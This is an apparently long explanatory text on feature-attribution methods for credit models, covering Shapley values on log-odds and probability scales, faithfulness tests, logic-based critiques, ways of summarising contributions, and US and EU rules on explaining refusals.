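Many classifiers calculate a score in *log-odds* and convert it to a probability at the end. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.20. A higher probability always means higher log-odds, so one might expect a contribution to have the same sign on both scales. It need not:

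| Features present | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Both | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Feature A raises the probability by 0.10 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.08 if it is added after B, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is +0.01. In log-odds, the same steps are +0.41 and −1.69, and the Shapley value is −0.64. The second step is much larger on this scale because it cuts the odds from 49:1 to 9:1.

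In this example, A raises the output in one order and lowers it in the other. In a logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds, each feature pushes in the same direction in every order, so its contribution has the same sign in log-odds and in probability if the reference is a single case. The signs can differ if the reference is a population. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) considers two equally likely cases with log-odds of 0 and 4. Their average log-odds are 2, but their average probability is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. If these are the reference cases for a model with one feature, and the explained case has log-odds of 1.5 (a probability of 82%), the feature's contribution is −0.5 in log-odds but about +8 percentage points in probability.

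Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases to measure how often a feature's contributions to the log-odds and to the probability have different signs in a logistic regression with two independent features. When the features moved the log-odds by typical amounts of 2 and 1, the signs differed in 6% of cases if the average log-odds were 0, and in 11% if they were 1. With a hundredth of that variation, the disagreement almost disappeared, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is nearly straight over a short stretch. At the larger variation, contributions to the final yes-or-no decision differed in sign from the log-odds contributions in 22% to 24% of cases.

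Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the lender uses, such as the decision if the model accepts or rejects applicants. But contributions to a decision change abruptly at the cutoff, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. Probability seems the better choice for a letter to an applicant, who is unlikely to think in log-odds. The explanation should state which scale it uses.

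Log-odds have an advantage for models that are additive on that scale. For a weighted version of naive Bayes, *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that the Shapley values equal the model's log-odds terms apart from a shift that is the same for every person. The difference between two people is therefore the same in Shapley values as in log-odds terms, but the shift can change the sign of a single term.

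### Causes in the world

Even a correct account of the model may say nothing about what causes the outcome. Suppose a model estimates people's body weight from the reading on a scale and the weight of their clothes:

body weight = scale reading − weight of clothes

If someone is wearing 3 kg of clothes and the reference person is wearing 1 kg, clothes contribute −2 kg to the model's estimate of body weight. This contribution is faithful to the model, but it doesn't mean that putting on more clothes makes a person lighter.

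If heavy and light people wear equally heavy clothes, the weight of the clothes isn't correlated with body weight. It helps the model only by removing an error from the scale reading. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give non-zero importance to suppressors, and presents this as a flaw. It is one if the method is meant to find features related to the outcome, but a method meant to explain this model should report −2 kg, because the model subtracts the weight of the clothes.

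A feature can also be informative about the outcome even if changing it wouldn't help the person. Sudjianto and Burakov calculate the weight of evidence that a piece of credit information adds once the rest of an applicant's record is known. In their illustration, similar applicants default 10% of the time, and taking one applicant's use of revolving credit (such as credit cards) into account raises her probability of default to 20%, which gives a weight of +0.81. They point out that this figure doesn't describe the effect of changing her balance. Paying off her cards might leave her probability of default well above 10% if the debt was a symptom of another problem, such as an unstable job.

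## Whether attributions are faithful to the model

A reader who interprets a contribution correctly can still reach a false conclusion if the contribution misrepresents the model. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, stability and completeness, which are all simpler to check.

An attribution is *plausible* if it matches what people expect. Loan officers may find it plausible that a low income raised an applicant's predicted risk, even if the model doesn't use income. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that gradually replaces an image model's trained weights with random ones. Some explanation methods still produce coherent, plausible pictures after all the weights are random.

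An attribution is *stable* if it barely changes when someone repeats the calculation or alters the case slightly. A method that reported +20, +15 and −10 for every applicant would be stable but useless, because its figures would not depend on the applicant's data. Faithful attributions can be unstable, because a small change to the case may cross a threshold where the model's output jumps.

Completeness only constrains the total. A faulty method could give our loan applicant +20 for debt ratio, +4 for income and +1 for credit history. These contributions sum to the required 25, but the one for credit history has the wrong sign, since adding credit history to any coalition lowers the risk.

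### Deletion and insertion

Researchers often measure faithfulness by removing features and checking how the output changes. A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with no features and adds them in the same order, and a larger area is better.

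With three features, we can use the average of the three recorded outputs as the area. The Shapley values rank debt ratio first, income second and credit history third. Insertion then gives risks of 35%, 60% and 45%, an average of 46.7%. Deletion gives 20%, 15% and 20%, an average of 18.3%. The break-down that starts with debt ratio ranks income first and does slightly worse on both tests, averaging 45% on insertion and 20% on deletion.

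The faulty attribution gets the same scores as the Shapley values because it ranks the features in the same order. Deletion and insertion curves can reveal a wrong sign only if it changes the ranking. If the test ranks features by absolute size, as many do, signs don't affect the scores.

### Infidelity

Infidelity uses the numbers themselves. It removes a set of features R, adds up their contributions, and compares the sum with the actual change in output:

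infidelity = average over R of [sum of the contributions in R − (v(all features) − v(all features except R))]²

This is the form that suits contributions measured in units of the output. Lower is better. The result depends on which sets the test removes:

| Attribution (debt ratio, income, credit history) | Insertion | Deletion | Infidelity, removing one feature | Infidelity, removing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
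| Shapley value (+20, +15, −10) | 46.7 | 18.3 | 25 | 25 |
| Leave-one-out (+25, +20, −15) | 46.7 | 18.3 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Break-down, debt ratio first (+15, +25, −15) | 45 | 20 | 41.7 | 108.3 |
| Faulty method (+20, +4, +1) | 46.7 | 18.3 | 179 | 32.3 |

Leave-one-out scores perfectly when the test removes one feature at a time, because it defines a contribution as the effect of removing one feature. When the test removes two at a time, the Shapley values score best. Infidelity is sensitive to signs, and the faulty method scores very badly when the test removes single features. But when the test removes pairs, the faulty method scores better than leave-one-out, even though leave-one-out gets every sign right.

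*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies such reversals, in which two criteria rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Besides infidelity, it considers comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output drops without the features an explanation selects. Both are reasonable interpretations of "faithful", so choosing to report only one of them in a benchmark partly determines which explanations rank higher.

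### Unrealistic inputs

All of these tests have to replace a removed feature with something, so they can create the same kind of unrealistic inputs as the marginal rule.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with an invented model that scores what a beer review says about smell. The model assigns each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. For the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it correctly takes "peculiar" as the opinion on the smell and returns −0.3. But if "Tastes" is hidden, the model assigns "horrible" to "smell" and the score drops to −1. As a result, the Shapley value of "Tastes" is +0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", although the reviewer's opinion of the taste has no bearing on the score.

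A deletion test that hides words in the same way as the attribution method would confirm the +0.26, since hiding "Tastes" does lower the score. But the test and the method rely on the same assumption about how to represent a missing word, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

Image benchmarks have to choose between black, blurred and noisy replacements for pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods by deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to this choice. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, found a more stable ranking, though for only three methods on one model. These are the insertion areas minus the deletion areas:

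| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

RISE hides random parts of an image many times and records the effect on the output. Ra-NEM, Møller and colleagues' own method, trains a second network to rank the pixels. The methods are in the same order in each column, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur.

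The full comparison applied nine methods to four image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs. Ra-NEM had the highest average score, 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.343 for a gradient-based version of SHAP. It came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on the other. The test favors Ra-NEM, because its training maximizes the same curves that the test measures, with the same kinds of replacement. Møller and colleagues also state that Ra-NEM's values give only the order of the pixels, not the size of their effects. Its values are therefore not contributions in the sense used here.

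### Retraining and randomizing

The ROAR test (remove and retrain) deletes the highest-ranked features from every case in the training data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Accuracy should fall more with a good ranking than with a random one. Because the new model has seen blanked-out features during training, the drop isn't caused by unfamiliar inputs.

But retraining produces a new model. If the data record income both monthly and annually, and the original model relied entirely on the monthly column, the retrained model can use the annual column instead and be just as accurate. The test would then count the monthly column as unimportant, although it determined the original predictions. The test also measures accuracy over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a feature's contribution to one applicant's predicted risk has the correct sign.

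The randomization experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* can also serve as a test, by comparing the attributions for a trained model with those for a copy with random weights. If they are similar, the attributions can't reflect what the model learned. Møller and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of attributions for 100 images and found 0.016 for Integrated Gradients and 0.051 for Ra-NEM, both close to the ideal of zero. An older method related to Ra-NEM scored 0.186. The test can only rule methods out, because a method that produced random numbers would also pass.

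### Planted ground truth

The remaining approach is to build a test case where the correct attribution is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) derives it from the trained model, because a model may learn something other than what was planted in the data. The framework starts from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures assembled from parts such as wings, beaks and feet. A part's importance is the drop in the model's output when that part is missing. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, so such pictures aren't new to the model.

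The researchers reduced the birds to silhouettes, turned the outlines into time series, and added a dataset of numerical tables with three features. They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. Some of the results:

| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, area under the curve | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
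| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |

Similarity measures the overlap between the attribution and the truth, with 1 as a perfect match. The area under the curve measures how well the method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 no better than chance. On silhouettes, LIME had the worst similarity of six methods but the best area under the curve. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the image into regions, which separated the bird from the background but didn't show which part of the bird mattered. The differences in similarity are small compared with the standard deviation across images, which was about 0.43 for the gradient methods.

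The plain gradient's near-perfect result on tables follows from how the researchers defined the true attributions for that data. They lowered one feature by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. KernelSHAP compared the case with a reference of zeros, so even an exact calculation would have lost points because it measures something different.

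On time series, RISE scored highest, with a similarity of 0.522, while KernelSHAP, which treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, scored 0.007. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method can be expected to do best on every task. Their measures come from research on where people look in pictures and are designed for importance values that are never negative. Even with other measures, the tabular data would have been a poor test of signs, because raising any of the three features can only increase the target value.

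### Testing the direction

The size and direction of an attribution need separate tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested both on 116 internal features of a language model, which are patterns of activity inside the network rather than inputs to it. The researchers changed each feature and compared the measured effects with the attributions. For a linear classifier built on these features, the correlation between SHAP values and effects was 0.256 for size and −0.054 for direction, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights correlated much better with the direction of the effects, at 0.410.

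SHAP would have done modestly well on a benchmark that measured only size. It may have failed on direction because the sign of a contribution needn't match the effect of increasing the feature, even in a linear model, as with the small flat's floor area. If so, the experiment is further evidence against reading contributions as advice about which features to increase, not evidence that SHAP miscalculated them.

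An outsider who has to trust what the lender reports can't use any of these tests to determine for certain whether the attributions are faithful, because developers can build models that receive misleading attributions. Sarpong and Commey list this danger among the common failures of attribution methods.

### The critique from logic

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, who work on formal logic, object to Shapley values even when the calculation is exact. In their alternative, a set of features is *sufficient* if fixing those features at their values in the case guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

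Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, present a very small example of the conflict. A model has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1 is 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Feature 1 is 1** | 1 | 1 |

In the case being explained, both features are 1 and the output is 1. Fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees that output, so feature 1 alone is a minimal sufficient set. Fixing only feature 2 at 1 does not guarantee the output, so feature 2 belongs to no minimal sufficient set and is irrelevant.

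The Shapley values suggest the opposite, giving no credit to feature 1, which settles the prediction, and all of it to feature 2, which is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 1.25 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its contribution averages zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its contribution averages +0.25.

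Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a larger example with four features and a prediction of 0. The irrelevant feature gets +0.172 and the three relevant ones get −0.120 each. The irrelevant feature plays no part in either fixing the prediction or changing it, so Marques-Silva and Huang reject the interpretation that the three negative features pushed the output down to 0 while the irrelevant one pushed against them. They also found cases in which an irrelevant feature has a larger contribution than a relevant one with the same sign.

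Of the 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, 61.7% have at least one case where an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute contribution than a relevant one. In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant feature has the largest contribution in at least one case. Each function has 16 cases, though, and as shares of all cases the figures are only about 10% and 0.16%. Most of these functions also don't resemble a model that anyone would train.

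Later work extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs more classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports similar problems in publicly available classifiers, including practical decision trees. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model with the same fault, so the problem isn't confined to models with sudden jumps. They want researchers to reassess the most important published conclusions drawn with SHAP.

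### Is an irrelevant feature unimportant?

The arithmetic is correct, but a feature can be "irrelevant" in this sense and still affect the model's output. In the small example, feature 2 changes the output by two units whenever feature 1 is 0, which is true of half the cases in the comparison. The contribution of +0.25 describes how this case differs from the average one, whereas relevance concerns what guarantees the output. The contribution misleads only readers who take it as a measure of relevance, although many surely do.

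Camburu and colleagues described the two ideas three years before the critique. In one example, a model gives a film review 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains only "good", and 0 if it contains neither. One explanation of the score for a review with both words is that "nice" alone is sufficient, so "good" is irrelevant. The other uses Shapley values, which are +0.4 for "nice" and +0.3 for "good". Here "good" gets credit because it would have kept the score at 0.6 if "nice" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues regard both explanations as true to the model, and object to benchmarks that treat only one as correct.

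A feature can have a positive or negative contribution and still be irrelevant to the decision, as the loan applicant's credit history shows. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 40% or more, and each feature can take only this applicant's value or the reference applicant's. If debt ratio and income are fixed at her values, the risk is 45% or 60%, depending on credit history, so the lender refuses her either way. No single feature guarantees refusal, and neither does any other pair. Her credit history is therefore irrelevant to the refusal, even though it contributed −10 points to the risk.

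The two explanations conflict here because they explain different outputs. If we score the decision as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, the Shapley values are ½ for debt ratio, ½ for income and 0 for credit history, which agrees with the logic. This scoring removes some of the apparent contradictions but not all of them, because the output in the four-feature example is already yes or no. A lender can easily check whether two explanations are of the same output.

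### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues say the problem lies in the value function, not in Shapley's formula. They propose a value function v(S) that is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. Applying Shapley's formula to this function gives the corrected scores, which are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2 in the two-feature example. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) shows that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

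This fixes the stated problem, but the corrected scores can't distinguish positive from negative contributions. Adding a feature to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, so no corrected score is negative. The scores sum to 1 instead of the 25-point difference between the applicant and the reference, and the −10 for her credit history disappears.

They are also hard to calculate, even for some restricted types of classifier, as *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proves. Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, approximates them, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample of cases, which guarantees much less than the definition requires. If the sample is the training data and no past applicant had exactly this applicant's income, her income alone will count as sufficient.

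The researchers compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring how much their rankings of the top five features overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The average overlap was 0.84 on a simple dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on one about incomes, and 0 on handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for the irises, but the rankings clearly diverge on the larger problems. The two tools measure different things, so the divergence doesn't establish which serves a reader better.

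### Sufficient sets and contributions together

A minimal sufficient set can be read as a rule, such as "with this debt ratio and this income, the lender refuses, whatever the credit history". It needs no reference and is easy to check against the model. But it doesn't show how much each feature contributes or in which direction, and one prediction may have several such sets. If a beer review calls the taste both "good" and "refreshing", and the model gives the same score for either word, then either word is sufficient alone, and a method that reports only one set omits half of the explanation.

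Sufficient sets can also omit negative evidence. Another of Camburu and colleagues' invented models adds up a beer's scores for appearance, smell and taste. A review with an amazing appearance (+1), a good smell (+0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6) gets a total of 1. The appearance alone is sufficient for that total, so the minimal set omits both smell and taste. The Shapley values include "bad", at −0.23, but don't show that smell and taste cancel exactly.

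Camburu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of explanation may be more useful together. The loan applicant could be told both: "Your debt ratio and income were enough for a refusal at our 40% limit. Compared with our reference applicant, your credit history lowered your estimated risk by 10 points on average, but not enough to change the decision."

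## Summarising many contributions: selection, grouping and reasons for a refusal

German Credit, a public dataset of loan applications from 1970s Germany, records twenty features for each applicant. Few people would read twenty signed contributions to find out why a bank turned them down, but a shorter summary can mislead even if every number in it is correct.

### Which contributions to show

Suppose a larger version of the lender's model has twenty features. It gives another applicant a risk of 45%, against a base value of 20%. Her contributions, in percentage points, are:

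| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +11 |
| Income | +8 |
| Loan amount | +5 |
| Credit history | −4 |
| Savings | −3 |
| Years in current job | −2 |
| Two other features | −1 each |
| Twelve other features | +1 each |

The simplest rule is to show the k largest contributions by absolute size. With k = 3, the summary lists debt ratio at +11, income at +8, loan amount at +5 and "17 other features: +1". The total is right, but the last entry makes the other features look negligible because it combines positive contributions of +12 with negative ones of −11. In absolute size these add up to 23 points, almost as much as the 24 points of the three listed features. The applicant also sees nothing that counted in her favor.

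Another rule shows the k largest contributions on each side. With k = 3, it adds credit history, savings and years in current job, and leaves "14 other features: +10". This takes three more rows, and giving both sides the same space makes them look about equally strong, although the unfavorable contributions sum to 36 points and the favorable ones to 11. If there is room for only four features, the two-sided rule shows savings (−3) instead of loan amount (+5).

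Ranking by absolute size is better for someone who asks what mattered most. The two-sided rule suits a loan officer who has to weigh the case for and against an applicant. With either rule, splitting the remainder by sign removes most of the problem but adds one row. The first summary would then end with "12 other features: +12 in total" and "5 other features: −11 in total".

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave language models the three largest SHAP values by absolute size, and the models wrote explanations for people with unfavorable predictions. One German Credit applicant was told that the loan length and checking account balance had counted against the application and that the credit history had counted in its favor. This is more balanced than a list of only unfavorable features, but the favorable feature took one of the three places,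 so the explanation left out the third-largest reason against the loan.

The same explanation compares the requested 48 months with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. This comparison is easy to understand, but it matches the contribution only if the SHAP values are also calculated relative to approved applicants.

### Net, gross and percentage shares

For the loan applicant of the earlier sections, the unfavorable contributions sum to +35 and the favorable one is −10. The net contribution is +25 and the gross contribution is 45. Either can serve as the total for percentage shares:

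| Feature | Contribution | Share of net | Share of gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +20 | 80% | 44% |
| Income | +15 | 60% | 33% |
| Credit history | −10 | −40% | 22% |

The net shares keep the signs and sum to 100%, but debt ratio and income together account for 140%, which will puzzle most readers. The shares also become absurd when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If credit history had contributed −34, the net would be +1 and debt ratio's share would be 2,000%. At −40, the net would be −5 and debt ratio's share would be −400%, even though it raised the risk.

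Gross shares always lie between 0% and 100%, but they don't show the sign of each contribution. "Credit history: 22%" looks like a reason for the high risk, although credit history lowered it. Gross shares also depend on how the summary groups the features. If the lender merges debt ratio and credit history into one entry of +10, the gross total falls from 45 to 25 and income's share rises from 33% to 60%, while the net total stays at +25.

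Both kinds of share are confusing when the output is itself a percentage, because a reader can mistake "debt ratio: 80%" for a risk of 80%. Percentage points avoid this and add up to a total the reader can check. Someone who still wants shares to compare many applicants should use gross shares with the signs restored (+44%, +33% and −22%).

### Grouping related features

Merging related features, such as several measures of debt, can also shorten a summary. One way is to calculate a contribution for each feature in the group and add them up. The other is to treat the group as a single player from the start, so that its features are always present or absent together.

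Adding the Shapley values of several features can give a different result from treating those features as a single player. Suppose three features produce 12 points when all three are present, and nothing otherwise. Each has a Shapley value of 4, so two of them sum to 8. If those two form a single player, the game has only two players, and each gets 6. The pair therefore gets 6 instead of 8, and the third feature gets 6 instead of 4.

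The general rule follows from the equal split of interactions. Take an interaction among m features, of which g are in the group:

- Adding up the separate contributions gives the group g / m of the interaction.
- As a single player, the group shares the interaction with m − g outsiders and gets 1 / (m − g + 1).

The two fractions are equal if g is 1 or m, and otherwise the first is larger. The two procedures therefore agree whenever no interaction joins two or more members of the group with a feature outside it. Additive models and models with interactions only between pairs meet this condition, and so does the loan example. Debt ratio and income together add 40 points if they come first and 30 if they come after credit history, and the average of 35 is the sum of +20 and +15.

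Adding up the contributions of the features in each group is easier, and the short list then agrees with the long one. Recalculating the contributions with each group treated as a single feature seems better if the reader would regard the group as one thing. It can also save a lot of computation, because thirty features in eight groups have 256 coalitions instead of about a billion.

Categories need grouping more than most features do. Many models can't take a word such as "rents" as input, so developers use *one-hot encoding*, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. Suppose the applicant rents, the reference applicant owns a home, and everything else about them is the same. The model predicts a risk of 27% for the renter and 20% for the owner. An attribution method that treats the columns separately will also run the model on someone who both rents and owns, and on someone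 who does neither. Suppose the model outputs 50% and 26% for these impossible people:

| Columns taken from the applicant | Resulting person | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Owns | 20% |
| "Rents" only | Rents and owns | 50% |
| "Owns" only | Neither | 26% |
| Both | Rents | 27% |

The "rents" column gets +15.5 and the "owns" column gets −8.5. Both numbers result from the impossible cases, and a renter would read the second as meaning that not owning a home had lowered her risk. Their sum is +7, the real difference between the two people. The sum is correct here because the housing columns interact only with each other. If housing also interacts with income, the impossible cases can distort the sum too, and only treating housing as a single player keeps them out of the calculation.

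Correlated features raise a similar problem. If total debt and monthly repayments rise and fall together, a model can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one without much effect on its usual predictions. The contributions might then be +9 and −7. The combined contribution, "debts: +2", is more useful to an applicant, but a developer should also see the gross total of 16, which ignores the signs, because an applicant with an unusual combination of the two features could get a strange prediction.

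When a column is duplicated, treating the copies as a single player can give a different total from adding up their separate contributions. In an earlier example, entering income twice reduced the sum of its contributions from +17.5 to +15. Treating the two columns as a single player restores the +17.5.

Grouping can also hide the main reason for a prediction. If the lender merges debt ratio (+20) and credit history (−10) into "borrowing record", the combined contribution is +10, and income, at +15, moves to the top of the list. A lender should therefore choose its groups in advance and use the same ones for every applicant.

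### Principal reasons in US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments. Congress thought consumers would benefit from hearing, for example, that they had recently changed jobs or were already over-extended, rather than just that they fell short of the lender's standards.

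Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the specific principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, explains the duty in its official commentary. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the main requirements are:

- The lender may choose the number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
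- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant might not see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence".

Selecting contributions by absolute size can make a refusal notice misleading. A notice can omit the direction of each factor because every factor in it is supposed to be unfavorable. If the lender printed only the names of our loan applicant's three largest contributions, the notice would wrongly imply that her credit history had counted against her. For the notice, the lender has to rank only the unfavorable contributions.

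The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of selecting reasons from a credit scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average is taken over either applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are the applicant's contributions with the sign reversed, using the chosen group as the reference.

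The two groups can produce different reasons. Take an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100, on which more points are better:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall from first average | Shortfall from second average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 38 | 34 | 18 | 14 |
| Income | 25 | 31 | 42 | 6 | 17 |
| Credit history | 40 | 32 | 44 | −8 | 4 |
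| Total | 85 | 101 | 120 | 16 | 35 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, her main problem is debt ratio, and her credit history is better than theirs. If she is compared with all applicants instead, her main problem is income, and her credit history counts slightly against her. The lender may use either comparison, but the first seems more useful to someone who plans to apply again, because it measures how far she is from the people who barely got a loan.

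### From contributions to reason codes

Lenders can express the reasons as *reason codes*, which are standard phrases such as "debts too high for income". A lender with a more complex model could derive them from an attribution in four steps:

1. Calculate the contributions to the predicted risk, using one of the two accepted reference groups.
2. Assign each feature to a reason code and work out the contribution of each code.
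3. Discard the codes that lowered the risk.
4. Rank the others and print up to four, without adding trivial ones to fill the space.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If the lender discards favorable features before grouping, the two measures of debt with contributions of +9 and −7 count as +9 instead of +2, and debt may become a principal reason even though it hardly affected the risk.

The CFPB also accepts any other method with results substantially similar to those of either comparison. For an additive scorecard, Shapley values under the marginal rule match either comparison exactly if they use its reference group. If the model has interactions, a factor has no score of its own, so it isn't clear what the Shapley values should resemble. This gives lenders some freedom, and an applicant can't easily tell how they used it.

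The conditional rule is a poor choice for explaining a refusal, because the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, and the rule can credit features the model never uses.

Some refusals need no attribution. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose the "key factors" behind a credit score, but the lender can't rely on these to explain the refusal. If overdue debts in a credit report led to the refusal, the notice has to give them as a reason.

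A lender can use a signed list of contributions to meet the US requirement to give reasons for a refusal if it keeps only the unfavorable ones and chooses the attribution method with these rules in mind. The law doesn't require the notice to include signs, sizes or anything in the applicant's favor.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB used to have guidance on how these rules apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 covered notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew 67 documents, including both circulars, on May 12, 2025. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* says that the bureau planned to review whether to reinstate some of them, and that its withdrawal notice did not question the content of any.

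The duty to give reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, not from the circulars. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* reports that the CFPB has since amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. The core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, not the statement of reasons. The commentary makes no exception for complex models. A lender using a neural network must therefore give the same specific reasons as one using a scorecard, although there is no longer a current federal circular on how to provide them.

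### The right to an explanation in the EU

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated system makes a decision with serious effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", but the information it gave her showed a very good credit standing.

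Equal weights would not have explained the refusal even if the statement was accurate, because they leave out the woman's values and the reference. An expert for the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula and the specific value the woman had received for each factor. Those values would have been close to a list of contributions, but without a reference.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the woman had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Its purpose is to let people state their view of a decision and contest it. The Court also referred to how far different data would have changed the result.

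A short signed list is concise and connects the person's data with the result. It explains the procedure actually applied less well, because an attribution method calculates the contributions after the model has calculated the score, and in a different way. It also doesn't show how different data would have changed the result. Our loan applicant's risk would have been 20% with the reference applicant's debt ratio and 25% with the reference applicant's income, but subtracting the contributions from 45% gives 25% and 30%. The lender should run the model on the changed data and report those results next to the contributions.

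The EU's AI Act adds another right for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. Under Article 86, as Van den Bulck and colleagues quote it, they can demand a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The largest contributions are natural candidates for the main elements. They don't show the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule the score, so the lender has to describe that separately.

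Article 86 appears to apply from August 2, 2026. Under the original *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from that date, and the exceptions do not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these sections now apply from December 2, 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include those that assess creditworthiness. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. Article 86 is not among the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended law.

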